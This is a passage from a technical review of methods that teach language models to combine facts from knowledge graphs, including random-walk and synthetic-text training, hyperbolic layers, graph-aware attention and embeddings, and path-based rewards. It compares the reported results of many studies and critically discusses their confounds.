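The large gain over single triples is good evidence that connected text can improve latent inference, but the network may not be chaining facts. A walk from A through B to C puts A and C in the same paragraph, so a network could learn to associate them directly and later pick C when asked for A's grandparent. As in the LLaMA-2 test, the question also contains only one relation, so the network doesn't have to follow two in order. Random walks also include well-connected entities more often than randomly chosen triples do, so the conditions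 differ in how often each fact appears in training. Karmim and colleagues also object that the training and test entities were not strictly separate.

In a second experiment, Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues applied the idea to written reasoning. They grouped similar steps from worked solutions into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a node in a graph. A random walk follows one solution for a few steps, jumps to a similar step in another solution and continues from there. They trained models for 500 training steps on these walks and 2,000 on the original solutions. The comparison models trained on the original solutions for all 2,500.

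Average accuracy across five tests rose by 2 to 3 percentage points for each of four models, for example from 44.8% to 47.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. That model's accuracy rose more on StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts, from 58.4% to 63.7%. On the three mathematics tests, training on random walks for 1,000 steps was too much and removed all of the average gain, perhaps because the models began to imitate the walks' abrupt changes of subject. The best walk length again depended on the task, at 10 for the two mathematics tests with longer solutions and 5 for the one with the shortest. The comparison keeps the number of training steps equal, but the text connects steps in an argument, so the results provide little evidence about stored facts.

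### Prose about pairs of entities

Most of what people want a model to learn is in documents that have no ready-made knowledge graph. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduced EntiGraph, a method for teaching a model the contents of a small collection of texts. Ordinary pretraining is inefficient for this because a model may have to be trained on a fact hundreds of times, in different wordings, to learn it, and a small collection may mention the fact only once.

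EntiGraph first has a large language model list the important entities in a document, which can be people, places or ideas. For each pair and each group of three, the model then writes a passage about how those entities relate in the document. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of entities, and a document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. EntiGraph never makes a list of triples, and uses the graph only as a plan for what to write about.

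Yang, Band and colleagues applied this to 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. They used GPT-4 Turbo to turn 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million tokens of new text, then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the new text. They then asked the model four-option multiple-choice questions without showing it the documents.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
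| Llama 3 8B before training | 39.5% |
| GPT-4, without the documents | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph text | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B before training, with retrieved passages in the prompt | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph text, with retrieved passages | 62.6% |

Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse. Training on paraphrases helped, but the benefit grew more slowly than with EntiGraph. The researchers stopped paraphrasing at 38 million tokens, so this comparison covers less than a tenth of the range over which they tested EntiGraph.

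Some of the improvement could come from GPT-4 Turbo adding its own knowledge to the text, but not all of it, because Llama ended up more accurate than GPT-4 was without the documents. The researchers checked a sample of passages against the books and found no false statements, though they expect more errors with difficult material such as research papers.

These results show that a model can learn more from documents when its training text relates their parts to each other. They don't show whether the model can chain facts latently, because it wrote out its reasoning before choosing an answer and each question was about a single article.

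### How rearranging facts could add knowledge

Yang, Band and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why EntiGraph helps more than rereading the source, even though it adds no new facts. In their model, the source documents cover V entities and state a link from one entity to another with probability p = λ ÷ V, so each entity has about λ outgoing links. They assume that the language model memorises every link in its training text and infers no others.

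At each step, EntiGraph picks two entities, x and y, at random. If a path leads from x to y through entities z₁, …, zₖ, the new text states these links:

(x, z₁), (x, z₂), …, (x, zₖ), (x, y)

In the film example, suppose it picks *Violet Tendencies* and Stockholm. The path between them goes through Casper Andreas and Sweden, so the new text links the film directly to Sweden and to Stockholm. The language model doesn't have to infer either connection because the writer has already done so.

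With enough text, the model will know every pair that has a path between them. In a large graph, the share of such pairs is close to:

C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

Here ρ is the probability that the links out from a random entity soon run out. One simulation in the paper has 100 entities and p = 0.03, so λ is 3. This gives ρ ≈ 0.06 and C ≈ 0.88. The source documents contain only 3% of the links, but about 88% of all the links follow from that 3%.

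The model also predicts that knowledge grows quickly at first, when almost every passage adds new links. Growth then slows, because the remaining pairs lie on few paths and take longer to come up, and finally stops. A curve of this shape closely fits Llama's measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens. The fit is only weak support for the explanation, since many learning processes rise quickly and then level off.

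If the explanation is right, EntiGraph avoids the compositionality gap by storing the answers. This is more feasible than storing every path, because a graph of 500 entities has about 250,000 ordered pairs, however long the paths between them. But the mathematical model counts a pair as known without recording how the two entities are connected. A passage about the film and Sweden helps with a question about the director's birthplace only if it includes that connection.

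### Text made from an entity's neighbourhood

*GLaM* (Dernbach, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) turns the neighbourhood of each entity in an existing knowledge graph into text. It splits any neighbourhood that is too large for one training example and writes each part out as a passage. A language model then produces questions and answers based on the same part.

The researchers compared several ways of writing the passages. The simplest puts one triple in each example. Another groups all facts with the same subject and relation, so a single example lists every disease a drug may treat. A third lists all of an entity's neighbours together. They also had a language model rewrite the passages in more natural wording, for example changing "Insulin human, rDNA origin" to "insulin therapy from recombinant DNA". For scientific authors, whose names give a language model little information, they added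 descriptions of the topics each person had written about.

They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on two graphs, one of diseases and drugs (UMLS) and one of computer science publications (DBLP). The scores below, which have a maximum of 1, measure how similar the model's answer is to the expected one, not the percentage of answers that are correct.

| Training text | UMLS, recall | UMLS, multi-hop | DBLP, recall | DBLP, multi-hop |
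|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Single triples | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Facts grouped by relation | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| All neighbours | – | – | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Rewritten passages | 0.72 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Topic descriptions | – | – | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Neighbours and topics, rewritten | – | – | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Richer text gave better results, and on the publications graph, training on single triples gave worse results than no training. In an easier version of the test that offered five options, the trained model's accuracy on multi-hop questions rose from 61% to 92% for the medical graph and from 28% to 73% for the publications graph.

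However, this is weak evidence about chaining. The questions labelled multi-hop ask for links that are missing from the training data, such as whom an author should work with on a paper with a given title. Recall of facts in the training data improved about as much as the answers to these questions, so the richer text may just have helped the model store facts. Topic descriptions and rewriting also add information that the triples lack. Grouping adds none, but it puts one-hop facts about the same entity side by side rather than joining two hops into a path.

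### Comparisons with equal amounts of text

A fair test of graph structure must hold the amount of training constant, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 partly do this. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesize-on-Graph*, point out that EntiGraph never relates entities from different documents. Their method, SoG, links any two entities that appear in the same paragraph anywhere in the collection, then follows paths that can cross between documents. A language model turns the paragraphs along a path into a connected account, followed by a question and a worked answer.

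They tested SoG on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions that require evidence from several news articles. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered 55.3% correctly. After training on SoG text 4.5 times the size of the original articles, it answered 74.1% correctly. The same amount of EntiGraph text helped much less, and its benefit levelled off or declined beyond 1.5 times the size of the articles. On QuALITY, where each question concerns a single text, EntiGraph did slightly better than SoG. Connections between documents therefore seem to help mainly when a question requires evidence from more than one document.

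The same study compares path lengths at equal amounts of text:

| Hops per path | 4.5 times the original text | 9 times the original text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | – |
| 2 | 71.9% | 73.5% |
| 1 and 2, mixed equally | 72.5% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 70.7% |

Longer paths gave worse results at both sizes. Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because most of the questions need only one or two steps. One-hop paths can produce only about five times the original amount of text, so longer paths become useful when more text is needed. But even a one-hop path joins two entities and a paragraph about each, so none of these conditions amounts to training on isolated facts.

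Another of their comparisons comes closer to isolating the effect of the connections. They had the language model compare randomly paired entities, with no path between them, and trained on that text alone. At 4.5 times the original size, training on it gave a score of 62.6%, against 72.9% for text based on paths. The graph may not account for the whole difference, because only the text based on paths came with questions and worked answers.

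*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) casts more doubt on the graph's role. It used seven fixed prompts and no graph. A language model followed the prompts to rewrite each document in forms that help people learn, such as a list of key concepts, a case study, a discussion between two readers or a teacher's explanation. The researchers generated as much text as the competing methods did (455 million tokens on QuALITY, the same as for EntiGraph) and kept the rest of the setup almost the same.

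At the largest scale Tang and colleagues tested on each benchmark, the seven prompts matched or outperformed EntiGraph and the other methods. This included MultiHop-RAG, where the graph should have been most useful. They conclude that better prompts can remove the advantage of more elaborate pipelines. They used SoG's published scores because its code was not available.

EntiGraph may therefore work more because of the variety of its text than because of its graph, which is one of several ways to make a language model write many different passages about the same facts. The result doesn't show that connections between facts are unimportant, because two of the seven prompts, one for the implications of a text and one for questions that require critical thinking, encourage the model to combine facts.

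None of these methods trains on bare triples, but Karmim and colleagues do. Each of their GPT-2 Small networks processed 39.3 billion tokens in pretraining, regardless of the data mixture. Latent two-hop accuracy stayed near zero whether they added single triples or paths that named the bridge. The paths had much the same format as the random walks for T5. This suggests that such paths do little for latent answers, but the researchers never had the networks write out the bridge, which these paths would teach them to do. The mixtures also differed in their share of ordinary biographies, which was 50% with the single triples and 30% with the paths.

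The choice of facts can also matter. In *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that a model tends to know about as much about an entity as about its neighbours in a graph. They used this pattern to predict which facts a model lacked, then fine-tuned two models on 4,000 single triples chosen using those predictions. On average, the models then recognised 67.7% of a separate set of triples as true, compared with 60.5% after training on 4,000 random triples. Choosing triples with a prediction that ignored the graph's links gave 65.6%, so using the neighbours added only about two points. The test contained only true statements, so a model that had simply become more likely to answer "True" would also have scored higher. Still, a random walk also changes which facts a model sees and how often, and the effect of that change could easily be mistaken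 for an effect of the connections.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared training on paths with training on single triples while controlling for how often each model sees each fact, how many tokens it processes, and how much practice it gets in writing out intermediate steps. Such a study would train one model on paths and another on the same triples in shuffled order, so that consecutive facts no longer share an entity. It would test latent and written answers separately. Without equal practice in writing out steps, the model trained on paths could do better simply because it had learned to name the bridge entity.

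## Graph encoders and curved geometry

Path training supplies a graph's structure through the training text, without changing the model's design. Researchers have also built that structure into the model's computations by adding a layer whose geometry suits branching data, restricting which parts of the input can exchange information, or using a second network, called a graph encoder, to turn part of a graph into vectors for a language model.

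These methods use the graph at different times. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) distinguishes graphs that supply evidence at prediction time from graphs that supply only training material. If the graph is used only in training, a model asked where the director of *Violet Tendencies* was born has to recall both Casper Andreas and his birthplace from its weights. A model given the graph with the question can take both facts from there, so a right answer shows little about what its weights have learned. However, *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026), which tried both uses of one medical graph, notes that a graph consulted at question time is easier to update and lets people inspect the evidence.

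### Why trees fit into hyperbolic space

In a tree where every entity has two children, the tenth level below the root holds 1,024 entities. If we place them on a circle of radius 10 around the root, the circle is about 63 units long on a flat surface, which leaves 0.06 units per entity. In hyperbolic space, which curves like a saddle at every point, the same circle is 2π · sinh(10), or about 69,000, units long, which leaves 68 per entity. The length of a circle in hyperbolic space grows exponentially with its radius, just as the number of entities grows with each level of the tree.

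Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, used this extra room to represent hierarchies. They worked in the Poincaré ball, which fits the whole of hyperbolic space inside an ordinary ball of radius 1. The distance between two points u and v is:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² ÷ ((1 − ‖u‖²) · (1 − ‖v‖²)))

Here ‖u‖ is the ordinary distance of u from the centre of the ball. Near the edge, 1 − ‖u‖² approaches zero, so even two points that look close together are far apart in hyperbolic distance.

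*Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning* (Katsman and Gilbert, 2024) illustrates the benefit with a tree that has one root and three leaves. Each leaf is one step from the root and two steps from the other leaves. On a flat surface, three leaves one unit from the root can't all be two units from each other. Spacing them evenly puts them only √3 ≈ 1.73 units apart.

Now put the root at the centre of a Poincaré disc and space the leaves evenly around it at an ordinary distance of 0.9. The hyperbolic distance from root to leaf is arcosh(1 + 2 · 0.81 ÷ 0.19) ≈ 2.94. Between two leaves it is arcosh(1 + 2 · 2.43 ÷ 0.19²) ≈ 5.60, which is 1.90 times as far. Moving the leaves outwards brings this ratio closer to the 2 that the tree requires:

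| Position of the leaves | Leaf-to-leaf distance ÷ root-to-leaf distance |
|---|---|
| Flat surface, any distance | 1.73 |
| Poincaré disc, 0.5 from the centre | 1.80 |
| Poincaré disc, 0.9 from the centre | 1.90 |
| Poincaré disc, 0.99 from the centre | 1.95 |

The ratio rises because the shortest hyperbolic path between two leaves bends towards the centre, much as the path between two siblings in a tree passes through their parent.

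WordNet is a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. Nickel and Kiela's method ranked its true links at 4.9 on average, where 1 is best, using five dimensions. Ordinary flat distances gave an average rank of 1,157, even with 200 dimensions.

However, a better map of a tree doesn't guarantee better predictions. Katsman and Gilbert re-examined several graph-learning tests on which hyperbolic networks had appeared to do best, and found a bug in a flat network used for comparison. Fixing it raised the flat network's score for predicting links in one tree-shaped data set from 72.6 to 98.7 out of 100, slightly above the best hyperbolic network, even though the flat network didn't use the graph. Hyperbolic geometry did help on a tree they built so that the entities' other features were uninformative. The hyperbolic network scored 68.4 on that tree and the flat ones about 55, where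 guessing would score 50.

### One curved layer inside T5

A fair test of curved geometry compares a curved model with a flat one of the same size, trained in the same way. Welz, Flek and Karimi (2025) made this comparison for multi-hop questions in *Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering with Hyperbolic Representations*. They used the 770-million-parameter T5 and the random-walk method of Misra and colleagues. After T5 had memorised the triples, they froze its weights and trained only soft prompts and one extra layer with about a million parameters.

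T5 has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output, and the new layer sits between them. The encoder's vectors are flat, so a formula called the exponential map first moves each vector v into the Poincaré ball:

exp(v) = tanh(√c · ‖v‖) · v ÷ (√c · ‖v‖)

The number c sets how strongly the space curves. If c is 1, a vector of length 1 maps to a point 0.76 from the centre, and a vector of length 3 maps to a point 0.995 from it. The hyperbolic layer then transforms the points, and the reverse formula returns them to flat space for the decoder. The comparison model instead uses an ordinary flat layer with the same number of parameters.

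The starting value of c depends on how tree-like the data are. Welz and colleagues estimated tree-likeness from samples of 1,500 training points, using a measure that is zero for a perfect tree. This gave values of c between 0.26 and 0.44 for the random walks. Values of 0.1 and 1 also worked reasonably well, but with c at 10, the share of correct paths fell to 2.2% on one data set and 0.2% on another.

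The graph is used only in training. At test time, the model goes through the two stages of Parse-then-Hop, translating the question and then completing the path. These are the test scores with the same kind of layer at both stages:

| Data set | Paths completed, flat | Paths completed, hyperbolic | Questions answered, flat | Questions answered, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 14.9% | 15.2% | 13.4% | 13.7% |
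| MetaQA | 19.8% | 25.4% | 19.2% | 24.7% |
| MLPQ | 72.1% | 74.6% | 72.6% | 73.4% |
| PQ | 11.9% | 23.2% | 12.0% | 22.5% |

The hyperbolic layer did better on all four datasets, but the gains vary widely. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it answered about 18 more questions out of 6,768. The largest gain in percentage points was on PQ, but PQ has only 191 test questions, so the difference is about 20 answers. The scores don't include any measure of variation between training runs, so the smallest gains are hard to interpret. MetaQA, with 5,942 test questions about films, provides the best evidence for the hyperbolic layer.

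Welz and colleagues attribute the differences to the shape of the graphs. In MLPQ, over 80% of entities have a single outgoing arrow, so the hyperbolic layer has little branching to represent. MetaQA's graph branches more, and its gain was larger. But PQ gained much more than MLPQ, even though it averages only about 1.15 arrows per entity to MLPQ's 1.04. The researchers also suggest that a low starting score leaves more room for improvement, which fits PQ better but doesn't fit 2WikiMultiHopQA.

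They also found that distances between the starting entity and the relations were nearly always larger in the hyperbolic layer on three of the data sets, and they argue that this keeps competing paths apart. The larger distances are weak evidence for that claim, because the hyperbolic formula gives at least twice the flat distance for the same two points.

The choice of training paths mattered far more than the geometry. For a comparison with an earlier system, the researchers added the paths behind the PQ test questions to the training data. The flat model then scored 89.0% and the hyperbolic one 94.2%. Curvature added 5 to 11 points on this data set, while training on the tested paths added over 70.

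This experiment tests what the model has stored, but it doesn't test latent answering, because the model writes down the bridge entity. It also doesn't separate exposed from unexposed facts, because triples from the held-out paths could still appear in other walks, as in the original experiment with T5.

The designers chose the curvature here, whereas the networks that Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied developed their geometry from training on single links. Other researchers now apply hyperbolic space to reasoning steps instead of facts. *HyperGuide* (2026) takes the partial solutions a frozen model could write, maps them to points in a Poincaré ball, and uses their positions to guide the model's next step.

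### Attention that follows the graph

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built the graph's connections into a language model's attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens. For each question, their system, *ReasoningLM*, must first retrieve a small subgraph around the entity in the question. The language model then chooses the answer from the entities in that subgraph.

To write the subgraph as a sequence, the system starts from the entity in the question and works outwards, visiting all its triples before moving on to those of its neighbours. It lists each entity or relation only the first time it appears. For the film example, the sequence could be:

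Violet Tendencies, director, Casper Andreas, screenwriter, Jesse Archer, place of birth, Sweden, year of birth, 1972

Each item becomes a single vector, the sum of the embeddings of the tokens in its name. The order alone doesn't show that Jesse Archer is connected to the film and not to Casper Andreas. The attention rules supply this information:

| Item | What it may attend to |
|---|---|
| A word in the question | The words in the question |
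| Casper Andreas | The question, and everything in his three triples |
| Jesse Archer | The question, Violet Tendencies, screenwriter |
| Sweden | The question, Casper Andreas, place of birth |

The model enforces these rules by adding a table M to its usual attention scores A:

attention = softmax(A + M) · V

V holds the information that the tokens can pass on. M is zero for an allowed pair and minus infinity for a forbidden one, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Information from the film can reach the tokens for Casper Andreas in one layer and the token for Sweden in the next. Each layer carries information across one triple, so a two-hop path needs two layers. The question words cannot attend to the subgraph, which keeps irrelevant facts out of their representation.

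The researchers adapted RoBERTa, an older and fairly small language model, to this format using 20,000 subgraphs and artificial questions, which ChatGPT generated for about $15. On Complex WebQuestions, the system's first choice was correct for 69.0% of questions, compared with 50.7% for the best earlier system. Without the attention rules, accuracy fell to 40.5%. That drop probably exaggerates the rules' benefit over plain text, because listing each item once loses many of the connections that a list of complete triples would keep.

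ReasoningLM also scored 98.3% on MetaQA's two-hop questions. Welz and colleagues' T5, which had to recall the facts from its weights, answered about 25% of the two-hop MetaQA questions that have a single answer. The models and question sets differ, but most of this gap probably comes from the subgraph, which contains the facts and narrows the possible answers.

### Graph embeddings in the prompt

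A language model can also receive a graph as vectors without any change to its attention. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model for Knowledge Graph Completion via Structure-Aware Alignment-Tuning*, used this approach to fill in missing triples. Their system, SAT, first trains a graph encoder and a text encoder together. The graph encoder produces a vector hᵢ for each entity, and the text encoder produces a vector dⱼ for each description, usually the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article. Their similarity is:

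Λᵢⱼ = (hᵢ · dⱼ) · e^τ

where τ is a number that sets the scale. Training raises the similarity between each entity and its own description relative to all the others. The researchers do the same for whole subgraphs and the documents they came from, so that the graph vectors come to reflect what the text means.

A small adapter network then converts the graph vectors into the form that Llama 2 uses for words. The prompt consists of an instruction, a question such as "(Charles Dickens, influenced by, ?)", and the vectors for the surrounding subgraph. The researchers freeze the language model and the graph encoder and train only the adapter.

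SAT's first answer was correct for 45.3% of missing entities on one small graph, compared with 34.9% for the next best method. In the Dickens example, it correctly answered "William Shakespeare", but the subgraph in the prompt contained only five entities, including Shakespeare.

The researchers also varied the graph information they gave the system when asking it whether triples were true. The system did worst with no graph vectors, better with vectors for the two entities in the triple, and best with vectors for the surrounding subgraph. Adding more distant entities helped up to two hops from the triple, but performance fell beyond that, probably because the extra entities were less relevant. These results compare how much context each prompt contains, so they don't show that training on connected facts changes how a model recalls them later.

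*SLiNT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also inserts graph vectors into the prompt. A separate graph model ranks the possible answers, and the prompt lists the top-ranked ones. SLiNT then replaces marker tokens beside the question and the candidates with vectors that combine each item with its nearest neighbours in the graph model's embedding space. Training keeps the language model's original weights frozen and adjusts a small set of added weights so that the model can use the vectors.

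On the graph FB15k-237, SLiNT's first answer was correct for 36.8% of missing entities, compared with 36.4% for DIFT, an earlier method, with the same graph model. Removing the inserted vectors lowered SLiNT's score to 35.2%, and removing a training loss that teaches the system to tell similar candidates apart lowered it to 32.9%. The vectors help SLiNT, but its advantage over DIFT is small, and it depends on the graph model for every question.

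### Whether language models use the graph vectors

*Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that receive graph vectors in their prompts. The usual task was to put an item, such as a research paper, into the right category. One model, LLaGA, averaged 84% accuracy. When the instruction asked for the *least* likely category, LLaGA still gave its original answer for about 97% of the items it had first classified correctly. Another model's accuracy dropped from 82% to 56% when the researchers only reworded the instruction. The vectors contained relevant information about the graph, but the models had learned to use it only in a narrow way.

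Petkar and colleagues (2025) asked whether the graph encoder is needed in *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* They wrote questions about invented subway maps, such as which route is shortest using only air-conditioned lines. Every model received the map as text, and some also received vectors from a graph encoder. On questions that required reasoning about the map, the models with these vectors did no better than language models with an ordinary soft prompt. *When Structure Doesn't Help* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, where prompts without structural information usually worked better.

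These tests show that a gain from a system with a graph encoder may come from the text or the extra trained parameters. They don't directly contradict SAT, because classifying papers and reading maps differ from completing triples. A convincing test would give a comparison model the same text and the same number of trainable parameters, as Welz and colleagues did for their curved layer.

### Separate weights for each entity

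A system can also store parts of a graph in weights that it loads only when needed. In *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) on the subgraph around each entity in MetaQA. With no graph in the prompt, the right adapter raised accuracy on relations with a single answer by 24 percentage points, from less than 1% without it.

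The adapters had therefore stored facts that the model could use in new questions, but the system still had to find the right adapter. Searching by similarity worked no better than chance, and the adapter of a closely related entity didn't contain the answer, so each question needed outside help to select the relevant part of the graph.

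## Graph paths as exercises and rewards for written reasoning

A path through a knowledge graph lists the facts that a question should require, so a program can also use it to generate exercises and check whether a model's written reasoning mentions those facts. The model needs the graph only in training and receives only the question at test time. Niraj Jha's group at Princeton University has published four studies of this approach since 2025, three in medicine and one in neuroscience. In all four, the models write out their reasoning before choosing an answer, so the results are not direct evidence about latent answering.

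### From a path to an exercise

Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, used a graph of diseases, symptoms and drugs with 9,958 entities and 44,561 triples. Their program picks a starting entity, favouring those it has used least, and a path length of one, two or three hops. It then takes random steps without revisiting any entity. A language model turns the path into a question, whereas random-walk training would use the path itself as text.

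One three-hop path starts at Au-Kline syndrome, which may cause drooping eyelids (blepharoptosis). Turner syndrome may also cause drooping eyelids, as well as cubitus valgus, an increased angle at the elbow. From this path, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a case about a 16-year-old girl with drooping eyelids and a question about which other physical sign a doctor would be most likely to find. The increased elbow angle was one of the four options.

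A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was then given the path and wrote a worked solution, called a reasoning trace. The program discarded exercises with formatting errors or near-duplicate options. It kept the rest only if two language models both judged that the answer was correct and that the trace followed the path. One of these two models had also written the question.

This produced 24,000 exercises, divided equally among the three lengths. Dedhia and colleagues left out longer paths because many joined facts in ways that made little medical sense.

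The questions don't always match their paths closely. One test question has a path that ends at nitric oxide, a treatment for high blood pressure in the lungs, but the correct answer is sildenafil, a different drug for the same condition. A model needs a fact from outside the path to answer the question.

### Tests with two to five hops

The researchers fine-tuned QwQ-32B, an open model that already reasoned in writing, on three sets of exercises with the same amount of computation:

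| Model | Exercises | Hops | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-Med-1 | 8,000 | 1 | 24 |
| QwQ-Med-2 | 16,000 | 1 and 2 | 12 |
| QwQ-Med-3 | 24,000 | 1, 2 and 3 | 8 |

Their test, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions from the same graph: 1,500 with two hops, 1,500 with three, 450 with four and 225 with five. They removed any training exercise with exactly the same path as a test question, but allowed parts of paths to overlap. Many of the tested facts may therefore have appeared in training.

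The trained models scored 10 to 20 points higher than the original QwQ and another open reasoning model, and QwQ-Med-3 was the best of the three in most areas of medicine. They also outscored OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of the time. That comparison favoured the trained models because they could take a majority vote over up to 16 answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one answer each.

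The researchers had a language model check which facts on the path appeared in each answer, then compared the results across path lengths. The trained models mentioned more of these facts than the original QwQ and answered more accurately at every length. On two-hop and some three-hop questions, the original model often mentioned the relevant facts but still chose the wrong option. On four- and five-hop questions, it mentioned far fewer of them and its accuracy fell sharply.

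The trained models' advantage was also largest on the hardest questions, but the researchers defined difficulty by how often the original QwQ failed, so its score on those questions was bound to be low.

### Scoring an answer against a path

Fine-tuning on traces teaches a model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, used the graph to provide part of the score. They trained Qwen3-14B on 19,660 exercises of one to three hops by imitation, then on another 5,000 by reinforcement learning, with two answers to each question. The score has two parts:

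score = R_answer + R_path

R_answer = 0.1 if the chosen option is right, −1 if it is wrong

R_path = 1.2 · coverage + 0.3 if at least two words match

Coverage is the share of the distinct words in the path's entity names that appear in the trace. Repetitive text lowers R_path, which is at most 1.5.

In the Turner syndrome exercise, the entity names contain six different words: Au-Kline, syndrome, blepharoptosis, Turner, cubitus and valgus. Gemini's trace contains four of them, so coverage is 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67 and R_path is 1.2 × 0.67 + 0.3 = 1.1. Its final answer is also correct, which brings the total to 1.2.

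The trace loses credit for using "ptosis", a common short form of blepharoptosis. It would get credit for the word "syndrome" even if it named the wrong syndrome. Kansal and Jha describe the reward as checking triples, but the formula ignores relations, so a trace containing the claim that Turner syndrome prevents cubitus valgus would score just as well. *Explore-on-Graph* (2026) uses a stricter reward, the share of the path's triples that appear in full in the reasoning. Gemini's trace could score at most two thirds on that measure because it doesn't include Au-Kline syndrome.

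A wrong answer can also score too well. If the same trace had ended with the wrong option, it would have scored 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, the same as a right answer whose trace mentioned nothing on the path. In the group's two later studies, only right answers earn the path reward.

The path reward has a practical advantage over checking the answer alone, because it can still rank two of a model's answers when both are correct.

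### How much the path reward adds

After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-14B answered 83.6% of ICD-Bench correctly, compared with 76.0% for the same model trained by imitation on all the exercises. The gain was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop ones (25 more correct answers out of 225), although neither model had trained on paths that long.

The model's best score, 89.3%, was on the five-hop questions, so extra hops evidently don't make these questions harder. One published answer suggests that the model doesn't need to follow the whole path. The question describes a 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, and asks what her doctor should consider before prescribing something to build muscle. The path passes through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide, but the model's answer includes neither. It reaches the right option in about one step, from the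 fact that anabolic steroids can cause birth defects.

The comparison model had no reinforcement learning of any kind, so the gains on longer questions can't be credited to the path reward specifically. Kansal and Jha separated the two parts of the score only for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and only for the whole test:

| Reward after imitation training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.9% |
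| Path only | 79.3% |
| Correctness only (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | 79.5% |
| Correctness only (0.1 if right, −1 if wrong) | 79.5% |
| Path and correctness (1 or 0) | 68.0% |
| Path and correctness (0.1 or −1) | 82.2% |

The correctness reward alone produced 8.7 points of the 11.3-point gain, and adding the path reward produced another 2.7. Those 2.7 points are uncertain, because adding the path reward to the other version of the correctness reward lowered accuracy by 11 points, and the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. When the researchers skipped imitation and started with reinforcement learning, the two rewards together gave lower scores than the correctness reward alone at all three amounts of data they tried.

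Which weights are trained may also matter. Imitation trained only a small set of added weights, while reinforcement learning adjusted all the model's weights. When reinforcement learning was limited to the added weights, the smaller model scored 66.8%, below its score with imitation alone.

### A graph from one neuroscience textbook

*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (Stephen and Jha, May 2026) repeated the approach with a graph built from a single textbook. A language model extracted triples from the text, and a smaller network proposed more. Two other language models had to approve each one, which left 19,755 triples.

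The researchers trained Qwen3-14B by imitation on about 14,000 one-hop and 25,000 two-hop exercises, then by reinforcement learning on 5,000 more two-hop exercises. They tested it on 1,000 questions each of three, four and five hops:

| Model | Three hops | Four hops | Five hops | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 81.2% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| After imitation | 88.7% | 88.3% | 84.8% | 87.3% |
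| After reinforcement learning | 90.7% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9% | 85.2% | 82.2% | 84.8% |

Imitation added 9.2 points on average, and reinforcement learning added 2.2. Stephen and Jha argue that imitation supplies facts while the path reward teaches the model to connect them over longer chains. The gain from reinforcement learning was largest at five hops (3.2 points), but it was smaller at four hops (1.6) than at three (2.0). With 1,000 questions per length, chance could easily move a score by a point or two, so this is weak evidence of a trend. They also didn't train a model with the correctness reward alone.

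The test questions again came from the same graph as the exercises, so the trained model, unlike Gemini, had practised on this textbook's facts and this style of question. Stephen and Jha acknowledge that a leading model would probably do better with the same training.

### Exercises with no paths

Dedhia and colleagues measured the effect of longer paths by comparing 8,000 one-hop exercises with 8,000 three-hop exercises, using the same amount of computation. The three-hop set gave clearly better results overall, and an equal mix of one, two and three hops did better still. But the three-hop set gave slightly worse results than the one-hop set on the easiest questions.

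But each three-hop exercise contains three facts, so the three-hop set could cover up to 24,000 of the graph's triples, while the one-hop set could cover at most 8,000. The improvement may come from learning more facts as well as from seeing them connected.

Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, show how far a model can get without paths. They built graphs of about 6,000 triples each for diabetes and gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. They then trained Qwen3-14B by imitation on one exercise per triple, with no multi-hop exercises. Another version added neighbouring triples from the same passage of the source text when generating each exercise. These are the results on questions written from paths alone:

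| Graph and hops | Before training | Single-triple exercises | With neighbouring triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroparesis, 3 | 91.0% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gastroparesis, 4 | 89.1% | 91.4% | 93.6% |
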